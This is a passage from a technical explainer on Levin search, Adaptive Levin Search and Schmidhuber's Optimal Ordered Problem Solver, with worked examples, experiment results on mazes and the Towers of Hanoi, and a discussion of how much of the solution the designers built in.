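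The universal search has to compete with every program on every formula that program solves. This includes the program that stores a satisfying assignment for F, even if nobody knows the assignment or has written the program. Every satisfiable formula has such a program, so if the search's slowdown were polynomial in the program's length, it would solve them all in polynomial time, which would imply P = NP.

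With Levin's exponential factor, the same argument shows no advantage over trying every assignment. A formula with 100 variables has 2^100 assignments. Storing one takes 100 bits, so the program that stores it gets at most 2^-100 of the time, and Levin search may need 2^100 steps or more to reach that program.

Conversely, if P = NP, a polynomial-time algorithm for satisfiability is slower than any other program, whatever that program's length, by at most a polynomial factor in the size of the formula.

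Hutter's algorithm has the same limit. The program with the stored assignment has a short correctness proof, since checking the assignment takes only a few steps and the rest is exhaustive search. Trevisan concludes that if the additive constant were polynomial in the lengths of the program and the proof, P would equal NP.

The argument does not exclude a slowdown between polynomial and exponential, such as 2^√l(p). The exponential-time hypothesis would have ruled this one out, because a search with that slowdown would solve formulas with n variables in roughly 2^√n steps. The hypothesis is false, but achieving such a slowdown would still require a far better satisfiability algorithm than the one OpenAI found. For a formula with 10,000 variables, 2^√n is 2^100, while the new algorithm's bound, with a constant of 1, is no better than 2^10,000.

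Trevisan's proof depends on a search that must do well on every satisfiable formula, including those that only long programs with the answer stored inside can solve quickly. A search over a series of related problems can do better by giving higher prior probabilities to the kinds of programs that solved earlier problems.

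## Adaptive Levin search: changing the prior after each success

Levin search needs about t(p)/P(p) steps to find a program p, so if p's prior rises from one in a billion to one in a thousand, the search becomes a million times shorter. But the priors can't add up to more than 1, so other programs get less time.

Raising the priors of programs that resemble earlier solutions can help only if the problems have something in common. In almost all sequences of solutions, one solution contains no information about the next. Schmidhuber, Zhao and Wiering (1997), in *Shifting Inductive Bias with Success-Story Algorithm, Adaptive Levin Search, and Incremental Self-Improvement*, acknowledge this limit but add that related tasks are common in our "highly atypical and regular universe".

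### Solomonoff's training sequences

In the mid-1980s, Solomonoff proposed a machine that alternates between solving problems and updating its prior. After solving a problem by Levin search, it spends about as long looking for a shorter description of everything it has solved so far. Patterns that recur in the solutions get short codes and therefore high probabilities, so the next search tries them sooner.

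One of his examples is learning algebraic notation. Given "35, 41, +", the machine should produce 76, and given "8, 9, ×", it should produce 72. Its programs use seven symbols: R1, R2 and R3 for the three parts of the input, and Add, Sub, Mul and Div for the operations. The program for the first input is R1, R2, Add. If all symbols are equally likely, its prior is 1/7 × 1/7 × 1/7 = 1/343. After enough examples, the machine learns that programs nearly always start with R1, R2, which raises the prior to about 1/7. Once it also learns that the sign in the input predicts the operation, the prior is close to 1.

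A trainer who knows a solution p can use Solomonoff's "conceptual jump size", t(p)/P(p), to estimate roughly how long the machine could take to find it. If the jump is too large, the trainer can pose easier problems first. Suppose a solution has three parts, each with a prior of 1/1,000, and testing a candidate takes a millisecond. Finding all three parts at once takes about a billion tests, or 12 days. A problem that needs only the first part takes 1,000 tests. If the machine then raises that part's prior to 1/10, a problem that needs the first two parts takes 10,000 tests. If it then raises the second part's prior to 1/10 as well, the full problem takes 100,000 tests. The three searches together take less than two minutes.

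Solomonoff (1989), in *A system for machine learning based on algorithmic probability*, considered how to design training sequences. He later described a method that works backwards from a hard problem with a known solution. The trainer breaks the solution into simpler functions and makes up a problem for each, repeating this until only the machine's built-in instructions remain. The trainer then presents the problems in reverse order.

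Solomonoff, in *Algorithmic Probability, Heuristic Programming and AGI*, estimated how much search time the updates could save. A solution with a prior of 10^-16 that takes a microsecond to test needs a search of 10^10 seconds, or more than 300 years. If the machine can compress the solution's code to half its length, the prior rises to its square root, 10^-8, and the search takes 100 seconds. He guessed that compression by a factor of two or three was realistic. His evidence was that a good compressor had shrunk a file of program code more than sixfold, though much of that came from long function names. The saving applies only if the new solution follows the same patterns as the old ones.

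The trainer also has to know the solutions. Alex Solomonoff, whose ideas appear in Grace Solomonoff's notes, asked how a machine could learn things that nobody knows. He proposed running short searches on all available data and using any regularities they find as the training sequence. He expected this to be very slow.

Little of this existed as software in 1986. The only program written specifically for the system compressed text by defining new symbols for recurring sequences. Gigamachine, a later implementation of incremental learning, uses Scheme. The *Gigamachine* paper (2017) recommends a language with as many suitable built-in instructions as possible, because the machine would otherwise need a long time and a longer training sequence to discover them.

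### Neural networks from short programs

Schmidhuber's early experiments used a fixed prior and a single search per problem. In *Discovering Solutions with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1995) and its successor, *Discovering Neural Nets with Low Kolmogorov Complexity and High Generalization Capability* (1997), he looked for simple solutions that would also work on new data. A neural network calculates its output using numbers called weights. Conventional training adjusts the weights to fit the examples, whereas Schmidhuber searched for short programs that write them.

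To see why this can help, suppose a network has 100 inputs, each 0 or 1, and adds up the weights of the inputs that are 1. Its output should be the sum of those inputs' positions, so input 1 needs weight 1, input 2 needs weight 2, and so on. Three training examples give only three equations for 100 unknown weights. If input 57 is 0 in all three, they contain no direct information about its weight. But a program that writes the numbers 1 to 100 as the weights is short, so the search finds it early, and the resulting network is correct for all 2^100 possible inputs. Weights without a simple pattern would need a much longer program, which the search would probably never reach.

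The search was a random variant of Levin search. Each trial picked a time limit at random and ran a randomly generated program for at most that long. If each doubling of the limit halves its probability, the search needs roughly t(p)/P(p) trials on average to find a program p. According to Schmidhuber, this kind of search generalised on several toy problems in a way that traditional neural network training could not match. Piepenbrock and Brugman (2020) have since published a Python version of the 1997 experiments.

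The programming language determines which networks count as simple. The original language resembled assembler, the low-level code of a processor. In *Searching for Minimal Neural Networks in Fourier Space*, Koutník, Gomez and Schmidhuber replaced its instructions with frequency coefficients, like those that describe a sound as a mixture of tones. A few such coefficients can describe many weights if the weights vary smoothly from one to the next.

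### A maze with a short solution

Schmidhuber and colleagues also tested Levin search with a fixed prior on a maze of 39 × 38 fields, 952 of them free. The shortest path to the goal took 127 steps. The simulated agent could sense only whether the way ahead was blocked and whether the fields to its left and right were free, so many places looked the same to it.

Programs consisted of nine instructions. Eight were of the type "walk forward until there is an opening on the left, then turn left". The ninth jumped to another instruction a given number of times. Hitting a wall ended the program and sent the agent back to the start.

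Levin search found a shortest path after 97,395,311 steps. The program it found walks to the fifth opening on the left and turns left, and does this six times. Its prior probability was about one in 3.8 million, equivalent to a length of 22 bits. The program itself takes at least 127 steps, so t(p)/P(p) is at least about 480 million. The search took only about a fifth of that, presumably because many programs soon hit a wall.

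For comparison, the researchers used Q-learning, a standard reinforcement learning method that estimates how much reward each action will bring for each possible input. When the learner could tell all 952 fields apart, it needed 694,933 steps on average, 140 times fewer than Levin search. Two versions without this information did not solve the maze within a billion steps. One could sense only which of the four neighbouring fields were blocked, and the other received a record of the last five instructions. Choosing instructions at random also failed.

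The comparison favoured Levin search, because only its programs could use the jump instruction and the maze had a solution that repeats the same moves. The language was also not universal, since its programs can't turn around in a corridor. Hutter cites this work as evidence that Levin search can succeed "when handled with care", and in this case much of the care went into choosing the instructions.

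### The update rule

Wiering and Schmidhuber (1996), in *Solving POMDPs with Levin Search and EIRA*, introduced Adaptive Levin Search (ALS), which changes the prior after each success. ALS keeps a table with the probability of every instruction at every position in a program. A program's prior is the product of its instructions' probabilities, which are equal at first. After Levin search finds a solution, ALS goes through it position by position and applies a learning rate γ between 0 and 1:

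- The probability P of the instruction in the solution becomes P + γ(1 − P).
- The probability P of every other instruction at that position becomes (1 − γ)P.

The probabilities at each position still add up to 1. The next search uses the new table. If a search fails, the table stays the same.

Suppose there are ten instructions, A to J, and testing a program takes a millisecond. Every three-instruction program starts with a prior of 1/1,000, so finding one takes about a second. After the search finds ABC, ALS with γ = 0.5 raises the probabilities of A in first place, B in second and C in third from 0.1 to 0.55, and lowers all others at these positions to 0.05. The program ABD now has a prior of 0.55 × 0.55 × 0.05, or about 1/66, while DEF has 0.05³, or 1/8,000. The last column of the table shows what happens if ABC is the solution ten times in a row.

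| Program needed next | Search time before | After one update | After ten updates |
|---|---|---|---|
| ABC | 1 second | 0.006 seconds | 0.001 seconds |
| ABD | 1 second | 0.07 seconds | 10 seconds |
| DEF | 1 second | 8 seconds | 34 years |

One update makes the search for the related program ABD 15 times faster, but after ten updates that search is ten times slower than at the start. The search for ABC can become at most 1,000 times faster, because the computer still has to test the solution once. Searches for other programs can slow down without limit.

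The rule also misses some similarities. BCA uses the same instructions as ABC, but all in different positions, so searching for it becomes as slow as searching for DEF. The table doesn't depend on the problem either, so in Solomonoff's algebra example, ALS could learn that programs start with R1, R2, but not that a problem with a plus sign needs Add.

### Seven goals in one maze

Schmidhuber and colleagues tested ALS in a maze of 23 × 23 fields with seven goals, numbered by their distance from the start. The agent first had to find goals 1 to 4, in order, in each of ten rounds. Ten rounds with goals 1 to 5 followed, then ten with goals 1 to 6 and ten with all seven. ALS updated its probability table whenever the agent reached a goal. One version also reset the probabilities to equal values whenever a goal was added. The table below shows the number of steps in the first round with each set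 of goals.

| Goals | Levin search | ALS with resets | ALS without resets |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 4 | 8,700 | 12,900 | 13,000 |
| 1 to 5 | 1,024,000 | 382,000 | 487,000 |
| 1 to 6 | 10,530,000 | 553,000 | 192,000 |
| 1 to 7 | 27,820,000 | 650,000 | 289,000 |

The easy goals worked as a training sequence. Levin search needed 17.3 million steps to find goal 7 alone, while ALS, starting from equal probabilities, found all seven goals in 650,000 steps. On the first four goals, ALS was slower than Levin search because many programs reach them, which left little to gain.

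These results use the best of 95 learning rates, and the step counts exclude the runs needed to find it. The best rate was 0.32 with resets but only 0.05 without them. Without resets, many of the higher rates kept ALS from finding many of the goals.

Practice on earlier goals could also slow the search for later ones. Ten rounds with goals 1 to 4 made goal 5 harder to find, so the version without resets needed 487,000 steps in the next round instead of 382,000. Solving goal 5 then made goal 6 harder to find. The simplest program for goal 5 ends with two identical instructions, "walk until blocked, then turn right". The best program for goal 6 is the same except that its last instruction is a jump that repeats the previous instruction three times. By rewarding the solution to goal 5, ALS made a jump in that position less likely.

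A slightly longer program for goal 5 ends with a jump that repeats the previous instruction once. Learning from this program would have made a solution to goal 6 easier to find, but Levin search stops at the first solution. Solomonoff recommended finding several solutions to each problem, because the best one so far may not help much with the next problem.

The researchers also combined ALS with the success-story algorithm, which undoes changes to the table if progress afterwards is too slow. Without resets, the combination reduced the first round with goals 1 to 6 from 192,000 steps to 85,000. At the end of the experiment, 63 changes remained, compared with 996 for ALS alone.

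### Optimal searches with a prior that gets worse

In his 2002 paper on OOPS, Schmidhuber pointed out that every search in ALS is bias-optimal for the current prior, but nothing guarantees that this prior is good. In the example with ten instructions, the 34-year search for DEF is bias-optimal for the updated prior, but about a billion times too slow when measured against the original prior. Schmidhuber calls this overfitting, because the prior fits the solved problems too closely.

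Schmidhuber's other objection is that the update rule is fixed. ALS can learn which instructions tend to work, but it can't learn a better update rule. If the rule misses a useful pattern, as it does with BCA, it will miss it on every later problem too.

The searcher could limit the damage from overfitting by dividing its time equally between the original prior and the updated one. No search would then take more than about twice as long as it would have with the original prior, and every search that benefits from the updates would keep at least half of the speedup. DEF would take two seconds instead of 34 years. The update rule would still be fixed, whereas OOPS divides its time in a similar way but also lets the programs it tests change the probabilities of the instructions that follow.

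## The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver: reusing earlier solutions

The Optimal Ordered Problem Solver (OOPS) changes only its store of successful programs between tasks. It has no learning rate. When OOPS solves a task, it freezes the program that solved it. Later programs can't alter the frozen program, but they can call it, extend it, or copy it and edit the copy.

The tasks come in a fixed order, and each needs a checker, as in Levin search. OOPS normally looks for a single program that solves all the tasks so far. In one of Schmidhuber's examples, a machine is taught to calculate factorials, and task n is to find a program that gives the right answer for every number from 1 to n. A program that passes the first five tasks may already work for all numbers.

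### Two searches side by side

For task n, Schmidhuber's method has five steps:

1. Set the time limit T to 2.
2. Spend at most T/2 on programs that begin with the most recent successful program, including that program without any additions. Test them on task n only. If one succeeds, go to step 5.
3. Spend at most T/2 on fresh programs, which have a new beginning. Test them on all tasks from 1 to n. If one succeeds, go to step 5.
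4. Double T and return to step 2.
5. Freeze the successful program and move on to task n + 1.

Both searches are variants of Levin search, so each program gets time in proportion to its probability. In the first search, only the added instructions reduce this probability, because the frozen part is already stored. Fresh programs can also use the store, but they need instructions to call or copy its contents.

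Suppose the language has ten equally likely instructions, each test takes 100 steps, and OOPS has reached task 20. A three-instruction extension has a probability of 1/1,000, so the first search finds it after about 100,000 steps. A fresh five-instruction program has a probability of 1/100,000 and needs 2,000 steps for all 20 tests, so the second search needs about 200 million steps. OOPS finds the extension first and freezes it.

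This choice may turn out to be short-sighted, because the fresh program might have solved all later tasks too, while the extension may need to be extended again for each of them. OOPS switches to a fresh program only when finding one takes less time than extending the old one again.

Sometimes only the newest task matters, such as when each task is to find a shorter route through a maze than the best so far. Fresh programs can then skip the earlier tasks, which would cut the second search in the example to about 10 million steps.

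### Why an extension can't spoil earlier tasks

Programmers who change a working program usually have to retest it on everything it could do before. OOPS can skip these tests because of how it builds programs. It runs each instruction as soon as the search chooses it, and adds another only when the program reaches its end and requests one. A program that stops, either because it has solved the task or because it has made an error, requests no more.

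Suppose the frozen program for factorials returns 1 for input 1, returns 2 for input 2, and requests another instruction for any other input. On input 3, the search tries continuations until one returns 6. On inputs 1 and 2, the extended program stops before it reaches the new instructions, so it still returns 1 and 2. The same is true of each later extension, so every extension that solves task n also solves all earlier tasks.

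If the frozen program makes an error or runs forever on the new task, it never reaches the point where the first search could add an instruction. Only a fresh program can then solve the task.

Growing programs this way also makes the code prefix-free for any single task, since a program that has halted can't be the beginning of a longer one. It saves time too, because if the first two instructions cause an error, the search never generates the 1,000 five-instruction programs that begin with them.

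A long program can still have a high probability, because the probability of each instruction may depend on the instructions before it. In many programming languages, an opening bracket must follow the word "while", so the bracket has a probability of 1 and does not slow down the search.

### Programs that change the search for their own continuation

Each task has its own tape, an area of memory that holds the program's data and a table of probabilities for the next instruction. A program can write to the tape, so its beginning, or prefix, can change the probabilities of the instructions that follow.

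The language in Schmidhuber's experiments has an instruction for this, called boostq, which takes the number of a frozen program and raises the probability of every instruction in it. According to Schmidhuber's *Bias-Optimal Incremental Problem Solving*, the table stores probabilities as fractions with a common denominator. For each instruction in the frozen program, boostq adds the total number of instructions in the language to both that instruction's numerator and the common denominator.

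Suppose a language has 100 instructions, each with an initial probability of 1/100, and frozen program 2 consists of five different instructions. Boosting program 2 raises the probability of each of its five instructions to 101/600, or about 17%, and lowers that of each of the other 95 to 1/600. Boosting takes a prefix of two instructions, one that supplies the number 2 and boostq itself, so the prefix has a probability of 1/10,000. The table below shows the probability of completing a program that needs only boosted instructions.

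| Boosted instructions needed | Probability without the prefix | Probability with the prefix | Effect of the prefix |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 10^-6 | 5 × 10^-7 | Half as likely |
| 6 | 10^-12 | 2.3 × 10^-9 | 2,300 times as likely |
| 10 | 10^-20 | 1.8 × 10^-12 | 180 million times as likely |

The prefix reduces a program's probability by a factor of 10,000, so it helps only if at least four boosted instructions follow. Programs that don't start with this prefix keep their original probabilities. In Adaptive Levin Search, by contrast, an update that favoured the wrong instructions slowed the whole search.

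OOPS also tests prefixes that boost other frozen programs or none at all. A prefix that rewrites the probabilities gets time by the same rule as any other program, and OOPS keeps it if it leads to a solution first. OOPS therefore looks for better ways to search as part of its search for a solution. Schmidhuber suggests adding more powerful instructions of this kind, such as one that counts which combinations occur most often in the store or one that runs an evolutionary algorithm.

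The new probabilities are temporary. If the program succeeds, OOPS freezes the instructions that calculated them, but the next task starts with the original table. *Teraflop-scale Incremental Machine Learning* (Özkural, 2011) describes a system that instead makes lasting changes, updating the probabilities in a grammar of the programming language Scheme after each problem. On a series of three small problems, inverting the functions x, 1/x and √x, the updates reduced the total time from 17.25 seconds to 9.98. Later programs benefit without needing a prefix, but raising some probabilities lowers others, as in Adaptive Levin Search.

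### Testing programs in limited memory

Levin's and Hutter's theorems assume unlimited memory, but a real computer has to reuse the same memory for one program after another, and each program may overwrite what the next one needs. Schmidhuber's solution is a procedure called Try.

Try searches through prefixes depth-first. It runs a prefix until the prefix needs another instruction, adds the first possible one, and continues. It abandons a prefix that causes an error or whose total running time, over all the tasks Try is testing it on, exceeds P × T, where P is the prefix's probability and T is the current time limit. Try then backtracks to the last point with an untested alternative.

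Suppose there are ten equally likely instructions, A to J, and T is 1 million. Fresh programs get half the time, so the prefix A may run for 50,000 steps, AB for 5,000 and ABC for 500. These limits include the time used by earlier instructions. If A requests a second instruction after 300 steps and AB requests a third after a total of 700, every three-instruction program that begins with AB is already over its 500-step limit. Try therefore goes back to A and tests AC. When T doubles to 2 million, the limit for ABC rises to 1,000 steps, which leaves it 300 steps after AB's 700.

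Before testing AC, Try has to restore the memory to its state when A requested a second instruction. It does this with a stack, a list from which it removes the newest entries first. When a program changes a memory cell for the first time since the search last added an instruction, Try saves the cell's old value on the stack. Restoring these values is enough to go back, without copying the whole memory or running A again, so Try runs A's 300 steps only once for all ten continuations.

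Try restores the probability table in the same way, so a boost ends when the search leaves the prefix that caused it. It also restores the list of tasks the prefix has already solved. All this restoring takes at most about as long as running the prefix did.

When Try tests a program on several tasks, it switches to the next task after every instruction. If the program quickly makes an error on one of twenty tasks, Try rejects it before running it for long on the other nineteen.

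Try must be able to interrupt every instruction and undo its effects, even a complex instruction such as one that plans a robot's path. Schmidhuber notes that programmers usually have to write a new interpreter for the language, because existing ones don't give Try full control over memory.

### The factor of 8

Suppose a program p has probability P(p) and needs k steps to solve the current tasks, including the checks. A bias-optimal searcher, which gives each candidate exactly its share of the time, would find a solution within k/P(p) steps. Schmidhuber's limit for OOPS is 8k/P(p), and he calls the method 8-bias-optimal. The 8 is the product of three factors of 2:

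- Each of the two searches gets only half the time.
- OOPS doesn't know the right time limit in advance, so it has to keep doubling T.
- Try has to undo the changes that programs make to memory.

If P(p) is one in a million and k is 1,000, the limit rises from 1 billion steps to 8 billion. At a billion steps per second, that is an increase from one second to eight. Schmidhuber expected the factor to stay below about 100 on the computers of the time, even with the overhead of measuring time and switching between tasks.

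As in Solomonoff's proof for Levin search, the factor of 2 for doubling ignores the case in which a time limit is just too short. Because Try restarts its programs in each round, doubling can multiply the running time by almost 4, which makes the total factor almost 16. The difference hardly matters when 1/P(p) is in the millions.

The paper's December 2002 preprint also contains a misprint that Schmidhuber did not correct in the 2004 journal version. Both give the running time of ordinary Levin search as O(P(p) f(k)), where f(k) is the best program's running time on a problem of size k. The constant should be 1/P(p). As printed, the formula implies that finding a program with a probability of one in a million would take a millionth of the time needed to run it. Later in the paper, the calculation of the factor of 8 correctly divides by P(p).

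### What is optimal

Schmidhuber claims that no bias-optimal searcher with the same initial prior and the same store of frozen programs can solve the current tasks substantially faster than OOPS. A searcher with a better prior or a more useful store can be faster by any factor.

OOPS also stays close to optimal for the initial prior, because freezing a program doesn't lower the probability of any program that already worked. Suppose the store contains two programs. A new program that calls program 3 stops with an error, but the search still reserves time for it. Once OOPS freezes a third program, the call works, and every other program keeps its share of the search time. Freezing therefore can't cause the slowdowns that updates can cause in Adaptive Levin Search.

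Reuse has a drawback from the start, because the designer adds instructions for calling, copying and editing frozen programs. Adding two such instructions to a language of ten lowers the probability of each instruction from 1/10 to 1/12. A program of ten ordinary instructions then becomes about six times less likely, whether or not the store proves useful.

OOPS may at some point find a program that solves all future tasks optimally. It cannot detect this, so it keeps searching for alternatives. In the preprint, Schmidhuber wrote that this wastes at most half of all future time. The journal version raises this bound to three quarters because he also counted the time lost to doubling the time limit.

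Schmidhuber toned down other claims, though the algorithm had not changed. In 2002, he called the method "optimally fast" and expected it to handle large problems "in an essentially unbeatable fashion". By 2004, he called it "in a certain sense time-optimal" and described bias-optimality as "a particular restricted notion of optimality" that may not suit every situation.

### The prior and the order of tasks

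The guarantee is relative to the prior, so OOPS can be 8-bias-optimal and still need 10^30 steps. Schmidhuber suggests using search time to measure how well the prior and the store together suit the task, since a near-optimal search takes longer when they suit it less. Solomonoff's conceptual jump size is a similar measure.

The order of tasks also has to come from outside OOPS. It doesn't break a hard task into easier ones, and it freezes nothing new until it has solved the whole task. A badly chosen sequence of easier tasks can take longer to solve than the final task alone. In *Abstracts of Selected Publications*, Solomonoff considered the training sequence perhaps the most critical component of his system.

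### A store that only grows

If a frozen program already solves the new task, a fresh program only has to compute the frozen program's address and jump to it. But this address may get longer as more programs are stored. Picking one of 1,000 programs takes about 10 bits and picking one of a million takes about 20, and each additional bit halves the fresh program's probability.

Reusing only part of a program is harder still, because the new program has to specify where the useful part begins and ends. A store of a million instructions contains about 500 billion segments, so picking one takes about 39 bits. That alone makes the search about 500 billion times longer, unless some segments take fewer bits to specify than others.

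Schmidhuber therefore expected much of the knowledge in later programs to be about how to find, edit and use earlier ones. OOPS would have to discover these later programs too. The most recent solution needs no address, because half of the search time already goes to programs that extend it. Schmidhuber mentions variants that also reserve fixed shares of time for the second and third most recent solutions, but this leaves less time for the rest of the search.

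### Environments that can't be reset

The Try procedure depends on being able to undo whatever a program has done. In a simulation, it can return a robot's arm to its earlier position and restore everything the arm has touched, but with a real robot this may not be possible. In 2002, Schmidhuber wrote that without resets OOPS "loses its theoretical foundation, and becomes a heuristic method", but in the journal version he wrote that it loses only parts of that foundation.

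OOPS also doesn't try to predict future tasks. Schmidhuber gives the example of an agent that may open one of two boxes in each trial. In trial n, the left box contains 100n Swiss francs and the right box 2^n, but the agent doesn't know this. The left box contains more in each of the first nine trials, so a search for the strategy that would have earned the most so far will choose it again in trial 10, when it contains 1,000 francs and the right box 1,024. A good reinforcement learner should recognise the pattern and switch to the right box.

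Schmidhuber outlined a reinforcement learner with two copies of OOPS. One searches for programs that predict the environment, and the other searches for actions with the highest predicted reward. He added that this is not necessarily the best way to use limited computing time.

*Goedel Machines* explains that some strategies would take too long to test, so any guarantee about them has to come from a proof. OOPS can search for such proofs because a computer can check a proof quickly and a failed attempt changes nothing outside the computer's memory.

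## What OOPS solved, and how much was built in

Schmidhuber tested OOPS on 30 exercises with ones and twos, followed by 30 versions of the Towers of Hanoi puzzle. A PC with a 1.5 GHz processor finished all 60 tasks in about four days.

### Sixty tasks

In the first set, task n was to find a program that writes k ones followed by k twos, for every k from 1 to n. For k = 3, the right output is 111222.

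In the second set, task n was to solve the Towers of Hanoi for every number of disks up to n. The puzzle starts with a stack of disks of different sizes on the first of three pegs. The player has to move the stack to the third peg, one disk at a time, without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving n disks takes at least 2^n − 1 moves, which is seven for three disks and more than a billion for 30.

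A short recursive procedure generates all these moves. To move n disks, it moves the top n − 1 to the spare peg, moves the largest disk to its destination, and then moves the n − 1 disks onto it. It moves the smaller stacks in the same way.

According to Schmidhuber, one earlier learning system had solved the Towers of Hanoi with three disks and another with five, while planning software tended to fail above 15. Planners search through sequences of moves, whose length grows exponentially with the number of disks. OOPS instead searches through programs, and the same program can work for any number of disks.

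The OOPS programming language was modelled on FORTH, a compact language that keeps its data on stacks. The OOPS language had 73 instructions, five of them specific to the tasks: two wrote a 1 or a 2, one moved a disk, and two swapped the roles of pegs.

| Steps so far | Time so far | Tasks solved | Program |
|---|---|---|---|
| 480,000 | Under 1 second | Ones and twos, 1 | Two instructions |
| 10 million | 10 seconds | 2 | Extension |
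| 100 million | 1 minute | 3 | Extension |
| 2.85 billion | Under 1 hour | 4 | Extension |
| 3 billion | A few minutes later | 5 | Extension, now 26 instructions |
| 30.7 billion | 0.3 days | 6 to 30 | Fresh program, five instructions |
| 30.7 billion | Under 1 millisecond later | Hanoi, 1 | One instruction |
| 260 billion | Over 1 day | 2 | Fresh program, eight instructions |
| 541 billion | About 3 days | 3 | Fresh program, ten instructions |
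| 679 billion | About 4 days | 4 to 30 | The same program |

The five-instruction program for ones and twos defines a procedure that does nothing if its input is 0. Otherwise the procedure writes a 1, calls itself with the input reduced by 1, and then writes a 2. For k = 3, it writes three ones as the input falls to 0 and three twos as the calls return. Finding this program and testing it on all six tasks took less time than extending the old program again. The solutions to the first five tasks did not help find the new one.

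Only nine of the 60 tasks required new code, and OOPS solved the other 51 by running a program it already had. It tested about 94 billion prefixes in total and executed fewer than four instructions per prefix on average. Most prefixes soon stopped or ran out of time. The run with 30 disks took 33 billion steps, about 5% of the total.

### How the first task set helped

The ten-instruction Hanoi program is:

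c3 dec boostq defnp c4 calltp c3 c5 calltp endnp

The first three instructions put the number 3 on the stack, subtract 1, and boost frozen program 2, the solver for ones and twos. The other seven define a recursive procedure much like the one described above. Codes 3, 4 and 5 stand for the three Hanoi instructions, though the paper assigns them differently in two places.

The Hanoi program uses the earlier solver only by making its five instructions more likely to be chosen. Three of them, defnp, calltp and endnp, define and call procedures, and the new program needs them too. It never calls the earlier solver itself, which would be no use for moving disks.

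Here each instruction starts with a weight of 1, and a boost adds 73. Before the Hanoi tasks, Schmidhuber boosted six instructions by hand: c3, c4, c5, dec, boostq and by2, which doubles a number. The weights then totaled 7 × 73 = 511, so each boosted instruction had a probability of 74/511, or about 14%, and each of the others had a probability of 1/511, or about 0.2%.

The prefix "c3 dec boostq" therefore has a probability of (74/511)³, about 0.003. It boosts five more instructions, which raises the sum of the weights to 12 × 73 = 876. All seven remaining instructions are now among the boosted ones, and each has a probability of 74/876, or 8.4%. The whole program has a probability of

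(74/511)³ × (74/876)^7 ≈ 9.3 × 10^-11.

Without the prefix, only three of the seven instructions have a boost, and the probability is

(74/511)³ × (1/511)^4 ≈ 4.5 × 10^-14.

The prefix thus makes the program about 2,000 times as likely. Schmidhuber gives the speedup as "1000 or so". That figure fits a comparison with the language before any boosts, where the seven instructions have a probability of (1/73)^7, or 9 × 10^-14. He estimated that the search would have taken several years without this speedup.

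The same arithmetic shows that the learned boost worked only when combined with the handmade boosts. The table gives the probability of the Hanoi procedure in all four cases. Without the handmade boosts, the most likely prefix is "c2 boostq", because 2 is then as easy to write as 3.

| | Without the boosting prefix | With the boosting prefix |
|---|---|---|
| No boosts by hand | 9.0 × 10^-14 | 1.8 × 10^-15 |
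| Boosts by hand | 4.5 × 10^-14 | 9.3 × 10^-11 |

The hand boosts alone would have halved the probability, because they made three of the needed instructions more likely but the other four less likely. The learned boost alone would have reduced it by a factor of 50. It makes defnp, calltp and endnp more likely but c3, c4 and c5 six times less likely, and the prefix itself lowers the probability by another factor of 5,329.

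### What the designer supplied

Schmidhuber first tried the Hanoi tasks on their own, using 71 instructions and leaving out the two for writing ones and twos. In a week, OOPS did not get past three disks. He then added the exercises with ones and twos to teach the system "something about recursion". He could choose them because he knew the puzzle has a recursive solution, so the training sequence contained a large hint.

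The numbering of the language's instructions was another hint. To use an instruction inside a procedure, a program puts the instruction's number on the stack, and small numbers are easier to produce. The number 3 takes one instruction, while 11 takes four (3, doubled twice, minus 1). Schmidhuber numbered the five task-specific instructions 1 to 5, which made them easier to use in procedures.

He also supplied a representation of the puzzle. Each Hanoi task starts with four numbers on the stack, one for each peg and one for the number of disks. One swapping instruction exchanges the source peg with the spare peg, and the other exchanges the spare peg with the destination, which are exactly the exchanges the recursive solution needs.

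Much of the recursion was also built in. Both recursive programs count down by one at each call and stop at 0, but neither contains a separate instruction for the subtraction or the test for 0. The instructions for defining and calling procedures do both.

Schmidhuber calculated that if the language had contained only the seven instructions of the Hanoi procedure, the procedure's probability would have been (1/7)^7, or 1.2 × 10^-6, and OOPS could have solved the ten-disk problem within an hour without any training tasks. (Six instructions would be enough, because one of the seven occurs twice.) A probability of (1/7)^7 is about 13 million times as high as the procedure's probability in the full language without boosts, whereas the learned boost raised it by a factor of 2,000. But choosing those instructions requires already knowing the solution.

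Schmidhuber's stated aim was to illustrate how OOPS works, not to find the best language for the puzzle. The experiment shows one instance of a program speeding up the search for its own continuation. Among the 60 tasks, the Hanoi procedure is the only reported case in which boosting an earlier solution led to a general solver.

Faster hardware could also replace the hints. In the preprint, Schmidhuber expected computers to become a billion times faster within 30 years. Such a computer could learn to solve the 20-disk problem in about a day, without boosts for task-specific instructions or training on easier tasks first.

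### A version with four instructions

A small 2026 re-implementation, cybertronai's *oops-towers-of-hanoi*, has a language of only four instructions. The pegs are numbered 0, 1 and 2, and the program tracks which is the source, which the destination and which the spare.

- M moves the top disk from the source to the destination, if this is legal.
- SD swaps the destination and the spare.
- SA swaps the source and the spare.
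- C calls the most recently frozen program, then restores the pegs' roles to what they were just before the call.

For one disk, the search finds M. For two, it finds SD M SD M SA M after 2,461 candidates, and for three, SD C SD M SA C after 3,232. The three-disk program does the following with n disks, if the frozen program it calls can move n − 1.

| Instruction | Source, destination, spare | Effect on the disks |
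|---|---|---|
| Start | 0, 2, 1 | |
| SD | 0, 1, 2 | |
| C | 0, 1, 2 | n − 1 disks move from peg 0 to peg 1 |
| SD | 0, 2, 1 | |
| M | 0, 2, 1 | The largest disk moves from peg 0 to peg 2 |
| SA | 1, 2, 0 | |
| C | 1, 2, 0 | n − 1 disks move from peg 1 to peg 2 |

The project's explanation mistakenly resets the roles to 0, 2, 1 after the first call, so the next SD would move the largest disk to peg 1.

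From four disks on, the same six instructions work without further search, because C always calls the program for one disk fewer. The developers checked this for up to 15 disks, which take 32,767 moves. Without C, the shortest program for three disks has 15 instructions (seven moves and eight swaps), and a program for four disks needs at least 29. Even with only three instructions to choose from, there are about 7 × 10^13 strings of 29 instructions.

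The example is so small because the designers simplified OOPS and supplied even more of the answer. There are only 5,460 programs of up to six instructions, so the search could not have taken much longer than it did. It tries the last frozen program unchanged and then tries new programs in order of length, without dividing time between extending the frozen program and testing new ones. The implementation also restores the roles after each call, which Schmidhuber's system left to the programs. According to cybertronai, the search would find a different program for every number of disks if the roles were not restored.

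The two systems also reuse earlier solutions in different ways. The four-instruction language has no way to change probabilities, so it can't reproduce the boost that sped up Schmidhuber's search. Instead, each new program calls the previous one. Its solution for 15 disks is a chain of 15 frozen programs, whereas Schmidhuber's procedure calls itself.

### Virtual robots

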